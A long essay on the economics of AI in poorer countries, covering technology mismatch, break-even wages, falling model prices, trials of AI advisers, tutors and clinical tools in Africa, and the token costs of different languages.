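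The new varieties also did badly in Brazil, which has very acidic soils and relies on rain rather than irrigation. In 1973 the government founded Embrapa, a research corporation with laboratories across the country. Moscona and colleagues cite an estimate by Akerman and others that Embrapa accounts for nearly half of the growth in Brazil's agricultural productivity since 1970, with benefits 17 times its costs. The same research suggests that one large laboratory with the same budget would have achieved much less, because it couldn't have fitted its work to so many different regions.

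Embrapa, which Moscona and colleagues count as a trait-taking success, only partly relied on adapting crops to local conditions. Its scientists bred hundreds of soybean varieties for the tropics, but they also worked out how to neutralise acidic soil with lime, which changed the land to suit the crop. Thanks to both, Brazil's Cerrado savannah, once mostly poor cattle pasture, now grows over 40% of the country's soy. Moscona and colleagues also start from famous successes and look for trait-taking in them, so their cases can't show how often the approach fails.

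### Useful technology that firms don't use

An experiment with soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, suggests a different reason why firms in poorer countries lag behind. David Atkin, Eric Verhoogen and colleagues described it in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017). They invented a tool that wasted less artificial leather when workers cut panels for the balls, and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all of the firms stood to gain from it, but after 15 months few were using it.

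The researchers suspected that the problem was how the firms paid their workers. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece. The new tool slowed them down at first, and they got nothing for saving leather, so they had good reason to tell the owner that it didn't work. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer at some of the firms a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the tool, and adoption rose significantly.

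Differences from rich-country conditions can't explain the slow start, because the researchers designed the tool for these factories. The firms' pay schemes can't explain the crop results either, because farmers' incentives would have to be worse for maize than for wheat in exactly the countries where maize pests differ more from America's than wheat pests do. Both mismatch and poor incentives can hold back technology, and the 15–20% estimate for mismatch leaves plenty that incentives could explain.

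Mismatched technology and bad incentives also overlap somewhat. In Sialkot, a tool that saved the cutters' time instead of the owner's leather might have spread at once, so one could say that the tool was mismatched to the pay scheme. Moscona and colleagues mention a similar case in which both countries were rich. Toyota let any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord to report a problem. General Motors understood the system and saw its benefits, but couldn't make it work because managers and workers in its plants didn't trust each other enough. In Sialkot, a small bonus was enough to raise adoption without any new invention, so it is worth checking for bad incentives before paying for a different technology.

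Employees have similar reasons to resist AI. A clerk who earns a fee for each form has little reason to tell the manager that software could fill in half of them. Such resistance could happen in London as easily as in Lagos, so it would explain low use in poorer countries only if it were more common there.

### From seeds to software

The crop studies show that inventors neglect conditions unlike their own, and that this neglect can do considerable harm elsewhere. They provide much less evidence of how much harm it would do in the case of AI. Even for manufacturing, there is less evidence than for crops. Verhoogen points out that recent growth in African manufacturing has added few jobs at firms with more than ten workers, and thinks mismatched technology is probably part of the reason, but says researchers still need to track which technologies manufacturers choose.

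In Moscona and Sastry's model, the harm from mismatch depends on how much of a technology is specific to one setting and how much is useful anywhere. Resistance to rootworm is very specific. A frontier model, which developers want to be good at everything, is probably more like a general improvement in plant breeding. If so, mismatch should harm AI users less than it harms farmers, though the harm may still be large for tasks that depend on local facts, such as advising on Kenyan land law.

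Pests are also close to permanent, while most of the conditions that matter for AI can change. Developers can add languages and collect new data, and prices can fall. To fix a poorly matched variety, a seed company has to breed another one, test it over several seasons and persuade farmers to buy it. An AI company can update a model for all its users in a day, and local firms can make some changes to open-weight models themselves.

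However, a gap that is easy to close can stay open if nobody profits from closing it. An economist writing on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues that mismatched crop varieties are a bigger problem where seed developers face little competition. AI companies compete hard for office workers who write in English, but they may compete much less for speakers of a language that brings in little revenue. Those speakers would have to accept whatever quality they get.

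The conditions AI depends on can change, which also makes its mismatch harder to study. A country's poverty affects how much text its people put online and how often the power fails, but it doesn't determine which insects eat its maize. A simple comparison of countries would therefore confuse the effects of mismatch with those of poverty. A better study would follow the crop research and compare uses of AI within one place. If a nurse in Nairobi gets good answers in English and bad ones in Swahili from the same model, neither the clinic's budget nor its internet connection can explain the difference.

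## When AI is worth its price at low wages

A seed bred for Iowa does badly in Kenya because the insects are different. An AI tool built for American offices could do badly there because wages are lower, so the tool may cost more than the labor it saves. If so, AI is suited to wages in the country where it was invented, as the argument's second premise requires.

### The break-even wage

A firm that uses AI to save labour pays a fee, F. It also pays for integration, I, which means connecting the tool to the firm's own records and training people to use it. Somebody then spends C hours checking the output. If the tool saves H hours of work before checking, and everyone involved earns w an hour, it is worth having when

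F + I + C · w < H · w

The two sides are equal at the break-even wage:

w* = (F + I) / (H − C)

A $20 monthly AI subscription that saves ten hours of work a month and needs no integration or checking breaks even at a wage of $2 an hour. At an American wage of $30, the ten hours are worth $300 and the employer gains $280. At $1.50, they are worth $15 and the employer loses $5. Two hours of checking a month would raise the break-even wage to $2.50, and spending $10 a month on integration as well would raise it to $3.75.

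If checking AI's output takes as long as doing the work, AI saves nothing at any wage, even when it is free. Even if checking is faster, AI can save nothing when the checker earns more than the person whose time it saves. If a lawyer earns five times as much as a clerk, two hours of checking by the lawyer cost as much as the ten hours of work saved for the clerk. This is more likely where skilled people are scarce and earn far more than everyone else.

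### Frontier models and small models

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's frontier model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charges the same for its frontier model, as the software developer Willison notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). For a small model, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of those prices.

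Suppose a firm wants to copy details from paper invoices into a database. ModelCompare's *Claude Fable 5*, a price guide, puts a typical page at 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Processing the page costs 3.6 cents with a frontier model and less than 0.05 cents with Luna. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to enter a page by hand and one minute to check the AI's version.

| Cost of one page | By hand | Frontier model plus checking | Small model plus checking |
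|---|---|---|---|
| At a wage of $30 an hour | 150 cents | 53.6 cents | 50.0 cents |
| At a wage of $1.50 an hour | 7.5 cents | 6.1 cents | 2.5 cents |

At the high wage, the clerk's minute of checking is more than 90% of the cost with either model. At the low wage, the frontier model's fee is the largest cost, and the firm can almost eliminate it by using the small model. The break-even wage is $1.08 an hour for the frontier model and just over one cent an hour for the small one.

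The small model probably makes more mistakes. If its pages take two minutes to check instead of one, they cost about $1.00 each at the high wage and 5 cents at the low wage. The high-wage firm should then use the frontier model and the low-wage firm the small one. The two models cost the same at a wage of about $2.13 an hour. This resembles the choice between methods of making cement blocks. The low-wage firm can still use AI, but cheap labour makes a cheaper model with more human checking the better choice.

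The cost of integration is harder to avoid. If the firm spends $5,000 connecting the small model to its database, and pages take one minute to check, it recovers the money after about 5,000 pages at the high wage and about 100,000 at the low wage. A bank may have 100,000 pages, but a small wholesaler probably doesn't. Local programmers may charge less, and ready-made software spreads the cost over many buyers.

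Speech can still be expensive. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute ($3 an hour) for its live voice model, plus separate fees for any other model that the voice model calls on. A call-centre worker who earns $1.50 an hour is cheaper, unless they spend more than half of the shift waiting for calls. Transcribing a recording costs as little as 18 cents per hour of speech. A typist would need several hours to do that, so the software is cheaper almost anywhere. Fees are also higher in languages that need more tokens to express the same thing.

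### Falling prices and longer tasks

These prices won't last long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million in December. The second model's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

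Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier analysis, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers it weaker evidence, partly because it doesn't account for models that reason at length before answering. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It argues that the fall for open-weight models probably reflects real technical improvement rather than changes in companies' pricing. Such a fall is harder to reverse, because companies can raise prices after a price war but can't easily withdraw a more efficient method once others know it.

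Token prices have fallen more slowly. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The decline is probably slower in part because a new model sold at an old price is usually better than the one it replaces.

These rates can be used to estimate how much later AI becomes worth its price at a lower wage. A wage of $1.50 is a twentieth of $30, so a fee that just breaks even at $30 has to fall twentyfold to break even at $1.50. That takes between 1.3 and 1.9 years on Epoch AI's estimate, and between 4.8 and 6.7 years if fees fall only as fast as Du's token prices. The delay could be much longer for tasks where integration is the main cost.

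The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI answers, thinks newer systems impose a lasting cost because much of their improvement comes from doing more computation for each task. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for this extra computation every time.

The cost can rise steeply for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent re-sends the whole conversation at each step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in a 10-step task and about 5 million in a 100-step task. At $8 per million tokens, the shorter task costs 44 cents and the longer one $40. Developers reduce the bill by storing text that the model has already read. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for stored text,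 which lowers the cost of the longer task to about $3.

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. Willison asked several OpenAI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost between 12 and 89 cents, depending on how much reasoning Willison allowed. At the highest setting, it cost more than the 63 cents for the model's predecessor, even though the new model's tokens were 20% cheaper.

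Results on longer professional tasks, however, show falling costs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of such tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Agents have therefore raised the price of the newest abilities, but the price of older ones has kept falling. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs $50,000 for the first AI able to do it costs $500 two years later if prices fall tenfold a year. Epoch AI also warns that the decline could slow, because very small models may never make good agents.

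Reliability affects the break-even wage as much as price does. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for the previous version. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one, and the person redoes every failure. Suppose also that each attempt takes a hundred agent steps, which cost about $12 without any stored text at the step size ModelCompare gives as typical. The agent then breaks even at a wage of about $3.80 an hour if it succeeds 41.3% of the time, and about $15 an hour if it succeeds 17.9% of the time.

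### What people can afford

Someone who has to pay before seeing any benefit may be unable to afford a subscription even if it is worth its price. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies the United Nations standard for digital services such as 5G broadband, under which a service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of national income per person. By that standard, a $20-a-month plan is affordable where yearly income averages at least $12,000, and an $8-a-month plan where it averages at least $4,800. The figures for GDP per person below come from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025).

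| Country | GDP per person | $20 plan as a share | $8 plan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | $53,431 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Argentina | $14,187 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Algeria | $5,364 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Bangladesh | $2,551 | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Angola | $2,308 | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Afghanistan | $416 | 58% | 23% |

Comparing AI's price with GDP per person understates the burden on users, because a typical person has less than GDP per person to spend and also needs a device and a data connection.

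AI companies charge less in some poorer countries. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go in India* gives the plan's 2025 launch price as 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60. A year's subscription costs about 2% of India's annual GDP per person. If the plan saved a user ten hours a month, it would break even at a wage of 46 cents an hour. Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India* reports that the number of paying Indian subscribers more than doubled within a month of the launch. But OpenAI discounted only this basic plan. Its two better plans cost about $23 and $230 a month in India, slightly more than in the United States.

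In November 2025 OpenAI began giving new Indian subscribers a free year. Those years are now running out, and subscriptions renew at 399 rupees unless the customer cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). Some people who try to cancel are offered three months at 99 rupees a month (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). The offer may appear after they say the plan is too expensive and they are leaving for Google's Gemini. OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it would show advertisements to Indian users of the free and 399-rupee plans (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

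These offers show that OpenAI will cut its price sharply to keep Indian customers while rivals compete for them, but not what it will charge later. The number of people who pay for the plan after their free year would be better evidence of what it is worth to them.

Using a free plan can be worthwhile even at the lowest wage, but the limits are tight. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that free users of ChatGPT could send ten messages every five hours before OpenAI moved them to a weaker model. That is enough for a farmer with one question but too few for a clerk with a day's invoices to process.

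### Robots and other hardware

People can avoid fees by running a small open-weight model on their own computer. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMersion*, describe a language tutor that runs on a $200 laptop and uses about one US cent of electricity per hour of study. They have not yet tested it with learners. If the laptop lasts three years and the learner studies for an hour a day, the laptop adds about 18 cents an hour.

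Robots have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts five years and does 2,000 hours of a worker's job each year. A firm that borrows at 5% pays about $6,900 a year for it, or $3.50 for each hour of work it replaces. A firm that borrows at 20%, as some in poorer countries must, pays about $5 an hour. If that firm's workers earn $1.50 an hour, the robot saves $3,000 a year in wages and is worth buying only if it costs less than about $9,000, or less still once repairs and electricity are counted.

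The software that controls robots is improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with simulated robots, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Better software lets a robot do more jobs, which lowers its cost per hour of work. But manufacturers still have to build motors and joints for every robot they sell, so prices are less likely to fall tenfold in a year. Cheap labour will probably hold back physical automation for much longer than it holds back software. This matters for poorer countries because manual work is more common there, and the World Bank expects AI's economic impact to depend partly on whether its abilities spread to manual tasks.

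### When low wages stop being an obstacle

Small models can now do short, repetitive text work for a fee too small to matter at almost any wage. Whether a firm should use them depends on how long it takes to check their output and whether the firm has enough work to recover the cost of integration. Low wages still make AI hard to justify for live speech and long agent tasks, but that will change within a few years if prices keep falling at anything like their recent rate. In the World Bank's data, the two main reasons firms give for not adopting AI are high cost and lack of knowledge. For many of these firms, the cost of integration may be a bigger problem than the fee.

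Even free AI would save employers less money where wages are low, so falling prices can't remove that kind of mismatch. But this applies only to work that a local employee could have done. Where nobody nearby has the skill, the local wage is a poor measure of what AI is worth.

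## Whether AI supplies the skills poorer countries lack

In a clinic without a doctor, AI may give patients a diagnosis they would otherwise go without, even though it saves no doctor's wages. The economist Daniel Björkegren (2026), in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, points out that Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States. High-income countries have 104 radiologists per million people, and low-income countries have about one, according to the World Bank. If poorer countries' greatest shortage is skilled labour, a technology that supplies expertise could suit them better than it suits the countries that invented it.

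### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

Acemoglu and Zilibotti argued that Northern machines suit the South badly because they need skilled workers, who are scarce there. If an AI system did the skilled work itself, that scarcity would become a reason to adopt it. The World Bank reasons that a technology does most good where the resource it adds to is scarcest, just as a country short of electricity gains most from new ways to generate it. Training a doctor takes almost a decade, so a government expanding its professions today may wait a generation for the full result. AI could take over some of a profession's tasks much sooner.

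Sometimes AI would lower the training a job requires. The World Bank expects that junior insurance officers could increasingly run branches if AI handled the risk and compliance work. In other cases, a task would pass to someone in a different job. A junior farm adviser with an AI tool could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to take a trained agronomist. These predictions are based on what AI seems able to do, and employers may not change whom they hire.

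AI can help people who lack a skill but hurt people who already have it. In 2023 researchers gave Kenyan maize farmers a chatbot that answered questions about pests and soil, which government advisers had dealt with only on occasional visits. At about the same time, AI was taking over account searches and standard answers from customer-service workers at an Indian outsourcing firm, providing a cheap substitute for the skill they sold.

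The benefit also depends on what else is scarce. A correct diagnosis of pneumonia does little good if the clinic has run out of antibiotics. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) suggests that the problems AI is best at easing may not be the ones that hold poorer countries back most. It cites as a precedent mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families through bad times. The evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

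### Basic in one country, advanced in another

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, work out who gains and who loses when AI can do expert work. Each person in their model has a level of knowledge, z, which is the share of problems that the person can solve alone. Someone who gets stuck can ask an expert. Each request takes the expert a fraction h of the time that the whole job takes the worker, so one expert can support

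n = 1 / (h · (1 − z))

workers. If workers can solve half of their problems and h is a quarter, an expert can support eight of them. People who know less do the routine work, and people who know more answer their questions.

AI joins this economy as a supply of agents with identical knowledge. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it knows as much as a routine worker and "advanced" if it knows as much as an expert. Where most people know less, it takes less knowledge to be an expert, so the same AI can be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one.

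The example below uses their model with invented numbers. In the richer economy, people are spread evenly over all levels of knowledge, while in the poorer one, the number of people falls steadily as knowledge rises. In both, h is a quarter, and the line between experts and everyone else falls where the experts have just enough time to answer everyone else's questions.

| | Richer economy | Poorer economy |
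|---|---|---|
| Problems the average person can solve | 50% | 33% |
| Problems an expert must be able to solve | 88% | 60% |
| An AI that can solve 75% of problems is | basic | advanced |
| Who changes jobs | The best routine workers become experts | The weakest experts move to routine work |

In the richer economy, AI makes routine work cheaper. The least knowledgeable people compete with AI and get help from less capable experts, so they lose unless the AI is good enough. In the poorer economy, the least knowledgeable people gain because AI is a cheap expert that can solve problems they can't. In both economies, the most knowledgeable people gain by handing routine work to AI, and people who know about as much as the AI lose.

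These results are for AI that can do a job by itself. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise. This kind helps the least knowledgeable people more than autonomous AI does, because it doesn't compete with them for work, but the economy as a whole produces less than it would with autonomous AI.

The model assumes there is always more work than people and AI can do. If computing became so plentiful that this stopped being true, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed. In the example, that would be 75% of people in the richer economy and 94% in the poorer one. The model also covers only mental work, and it assumes that wrong advice is useless but does no harm.

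### Advice for shopkeepers, teachers and pupils

AI advice harmed some businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, in which a randomly selected group received a business assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. In the published version, businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, though the gain is less certain than the loss.

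The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. Suppose the assistant suggests a price cut, a new product and a loan. Picking the one that fits takes knowledge of the local market, and an owner without it may pick the one that loses money. The assistant supplied ideas but apparently not the judgement to choose among them, which may be the scarcer part of a good manager's expertise.

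Looking up facts takes less judgement. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent 40,350 questions to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. Only 19% of the teachers surveyed had a bachelor's degree, and primary classes in the country average 42 pupils per teacher. About 69% of the questions asked for facts or explanations of concepts. For a sample of the questions, 25 teachers from around the world rated the chatbot's answers and Google's search results without being told which came from AI. They judged that 10% of the chatbot's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web results.

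The chatbot was also cheaper. Loading an average web result took about 3,100 times as much mobile data as receiving an AI answer. In 2024, a thousand AI answers cost $0.30, including the computing, while the data for a thousand web results cost $2.41. Two years earlier, those answers would have cost $30.70.

The study is good evidence that a chatbot can be a better reference source than the web for someone with a small screen and a slow connection. It is only weak evidence that teaching improved, because it had no comparison group and did not measure what pupils learned. The median teacher sent about three questions a month, and the share of teachers active in a given month fell from 70% to roughly 25% over the study. The few teachers with degrees used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the Kenyan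 finding that people who start with more skill gain more.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana that did measure learning. The trial randomly assigned five schools to use Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, and six to carry on without it. Children in the Rori schools spent an hour a week on short lessons at their own level. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. The difference of 0.36 standard deviations would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, for as little as $5 a year.

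There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The children with Rori got an extra hour of maths each week, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of more practice. The trial included only eleven schools, and the researchers calculated statistical significance as though they had assigned each child separately, which overstates the certainty of the result. About 30% of the children in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. Rising Academies, which made Rori, also runs the schools and employs one of the researchers.

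Across six studies of AI tutoring in five countries, including this one, the average gain was 0.12 standard deviations, a third of Rori's, according to a review that the World Bank cites. That is still about as much as students in a poorer country learn in half a year of ordinary schooling. The World Bank warns that published pilots may overstate the average effect, and finds that AI tutors work best alongside a teacher. In a Turkish trial, students who practised with an ordinary chat interface did worse once it was taken away than students who had never had it. A version designed to stop students from taking shortcuts reduced this effect.

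### Messages for mothers and second opinions for clinicians

PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses AI in a more limited way. It sends advice and appointment reminders and lets women text questions to a helpdesk. Software identifies the topic and urgency of each question, answers about 86% of them automatically, and passes the rest to trained staff, who reply to urgent ones within a minute. The service is free and works on basic phones.

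Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, recruited 6,139 women at 40 health facilities and invited those at a randomly chosen half of the facilities to enrol in the platform. They grouped the results into six areas and found small gains, of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, in five, including knowledge, preparation for birth and care of newborns. They found no significant effect on the sixth, seeking care for danger signs, which is perhaps the most important for saving lives. The women reported the results themselves, and the trial was too small to detect changes in health. It also tested the whole service, including its reminders, which could have produced much of the benefit without any AI.

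Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. All the clinicians who answered a survey said it improved their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. But both organisations had an interest in a good result, and clinicians' approval doesn't show that the tool helped their patients.

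A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) covers 9,691 patients seen at 16 Penda clinics by 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but have less training than doctors. About half of the officers had the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD gives the rates as 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the officers with AI kept better notes and planned treatment better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe.

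The trial could have missed a real benefit. Only about 200 treatments failed, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public reports that a clinician credits AI Consult with helping to catch a child's heart problem and says the child "would have just gone home" otherwise. If missed, the problem might not have caused visible harm for months. Even so, the result shows that better paperwork and better decisions do not necessarily make patients healthier quickly.

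Results in health care are no stronger. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, note that chatbots match general physicians on written tests and simulated patients, but that fewer studies have involved real patients. In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, AI did not reliably spot missed diagnoses. Health workers found its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad, as were the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya. In Rwanda, researchers wanted AI to make referral decisions from recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. The World Bank concludes that chatbots for front-line health care are "not yet a priority".

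Very little research on AI in health care can show whether AI supplies the skills poorer countries lack. A review for the World Bank screened more than 280,000 papers and found 9,762 studies of health interventions that used AI. Only 57 of them tested a tool for front-line care in a low-resource setting, with real patients and the staff it was meant for. Of those, 17 (0.2% of the 9,762) measured the tool's causal effect on patients' health or on the amount, quality or cost of care, so fewer than 17 may have measured health itself.

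All of these chatbot trials also used models much weaker than today's. A newer model would probably miss fewer diagnoses and make fewer bad suggestions, but a health worker who can't tell which suggestions to ignore might still follow the bad ones that remain.

### Machines that read the scan themselves

The World Bank is more confident about AI that reads medical images. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening for diabetic eye disease, a leading cause of blindness, examined 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their eye images immediately than when they had to wait for a person to grade them. Neither trial measured how many people kept their sight.

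Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. An Indian government assessment found one such program more accurate and cheaper than radiologists in Maharashtra. But at health camps in Nigeria, adding AI-read X-rays to a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. The clinics in Maharashtra already took X-rays, so the software replaced only the reading, whereas portable X-ray machines were a large part of the expense in Nigeria.

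Image-reading software requires less of its user than AI Consult does. It does the specialist's whole task, and the nurse acts on the result without having to weigh the software's reasoning or choose among suggestions.

### Abundant information and abundant intelligence

Björkegren draws a related distinction between making information abundant and making intelligence abundant. The chatbots of about 2024 were good at finding existing knowledge, and most AI projects in poorer countries still aim to provide information through cheap tools on ordinary phones. Frontier models can increasingly plan, use other software and finish tasks with many steps. Björkegren thinks abundant intelligence could change poorer economies much more than abundant information, or leave them further behind.

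Poorer countries risk falling behind because of how companies currently use such models. Firms in rich countries give AI to their existing managers, technicians and professionals, who start with slides and emails and move on to harder work. Björkegren calls this "grafting". It depends on knowledge workers, who make up 41% of workers in high-income countries but under 10% in low- and middle-income ones. If AI made each of them 20% more productive, the gain would equal about eight extra knowledge workers for every 100 workers in a rich country and fewer than two in a poorer one.

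Full automation could work even where there are few knowledge workers. Someone with little education could ask AI for a complete marketing strategy, whereas today's tools are better suited to helping a professional reformat a spreadsheet. In rich countries, many people worried about jobs want AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Björkegren thinks the more urgent problem in low-income countries may be how to provide expert services with so few experts.

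The returns to these skills could still be low. Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists would do much for small farms, because other things hold farming back. The wage premium for a college education is slightly higher in lower-income countries, which suggests that knowledge has value there. But many graduates earn more by emigrating, and others stay and work on rich countries' problems in call centres and outsourcing firms. More hopefully, Björkegren suggests that very cheap intelligence would be worth using on problems that never justified hiring a person, such as a small manufacturer's product designs.

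Poorer countries might also adopt automated services faster, because they have fewer professionals to resist them. A proposed law in New York would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licensed human. In Kenya, 90% of people settle disputes outside the formal courts, so AI mediation would displace few lawyers. But weaker professional rules also leave patients and clients with less protection, and someone harmed by a medical chatbot may have nobody to sue.

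### Assistance or automation, and for whom

Ide and Talamàs find that AI advisers help the least knowledgeable people most, while Björkegren expects AI assistants to favour rich countries. These views are compatible because Björkegren is describing a different group of users, existing experts, whose time the tools save. If such a tool doubled the output of every Kenyan doctor, Kenya would have the equivalent of four doctors per 10,000 people, about a ninth of the American figure. Each Kenyan doctor would have to do the work of 18 to match the United States.

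That kind of assistance is still useful where a country has plenty of professionals who are short of time. Brazil already had the teachers, and in an experiment there, software took over grading and commenting on school essays. Teachers so spent more time discussing the writing with their students, who then did better on a college entrance exam.

An AI adviser for people with less training, like the one in Ide and Talamàs's model, can reach many more users. AI Consult is an example, since it advises clinical officers, who do work that a doctor might do elsewhere. But users have to recognise good advice, and the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs and the Nigerian health workers struggled to do so. An open-ended adviser therefore looks like a poor design for less skilled users, at least without training or a narrower choice of actions.

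With automation, the user does not have to make that judgement, but somebody still has to establish that the system works. Specialists can check thousands of an eye-screening system's readings before a clinic relies on it, and the result leads to a simple decision about whether to refer the patient. A marketing strategy is much harder to test, because nobody knows how the shop would have done without it. Björkegren expects even automated systems to need oversight from people with deep expertise, and perhaps only wealthier developing countries such as Brazil and India have enough of them. In Sierra Leone, the most appropriate tasks to automate may therefore be narrow ones that experts elsewhere can test on local cases. PROMPTS is only partly automated, with software answering the routine questions and a small number of trained people handling the dangerous ones.

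Automation is least appropriate where the skill it replaces is already plentiful. A country can have too few radiologists and plenty of clerks. Acemoglu's objection to automating routine mental work applies to the Indian customer-service workers, whatever AI does for Kenyan farmers. People in the middle may also lose, because in the model, AI that counts as advanced pushes the weakest experts back into routine work. The World Bank also worries that if AI makes radiology or teaching a less attractive career, it could worsen the shortage it was meant to relieve and leave fewer people able to check the machines.

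Developers have an incentive to automate knowledge work because doing so could save high wages in rich countries. Poorer countries may therefore get automated experts even if no one designs the technology for them. But an automated accountant built for American firms will handle American tax law best, and a shopkeeper in Freetown who has never employed an accountant will find it hard to notice its mistakes.

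## Language, data and infrastructure that AI takes for granted

An AI system can reflect other conditions in the country that produced it besides wages. A typical AI office assistant works best for someone who writes in English, keeps records on a computer and has a steady internet connection. Fewer people in poorer countries fit that description, but some of what they lack would slow any modern technology. A village without electricity, for example, can't run a refrigerator. One way to tell whether an obstacle comes from the system's design or from general poverty is to ask whether a different design at a similar cost would remove it.

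### Why a few languages dominate

Language models learn mostly from text on the web. According to the World Bank, English accounts for 43% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and for 61% of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Only about 5% of people speak English as their first language, as Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*.

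The amount of digital text in a language matters more for training AI than the number of people who speak it. Swedish, Finnish and Catalan have plenty. Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, has so little that researchers class it as a low-resource language. Poverty is part of the reason, since people without computers put little text online. Many African countries also run their schools and courts largely in English, French or Portuguese, so less is written in local languages. Developers can't train a model on text that nobody has written, but they decide how much of the existing text to use and whether to pay for more.

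### How splitting text raises the price

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. To build a typical tokenizer, developers start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. They repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of writing, until they have a fixed number of tokens, such as 200,000. Common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that barely appears in the sample stay split into many.

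The token premium measures the result:

premium = tokens needed for a text in one language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured the premium using professional translations of the same news articles. For the median language, it ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The table gives some of the results.

| Language | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek (China) | Alibaba (China) | Mistral (France) |
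|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
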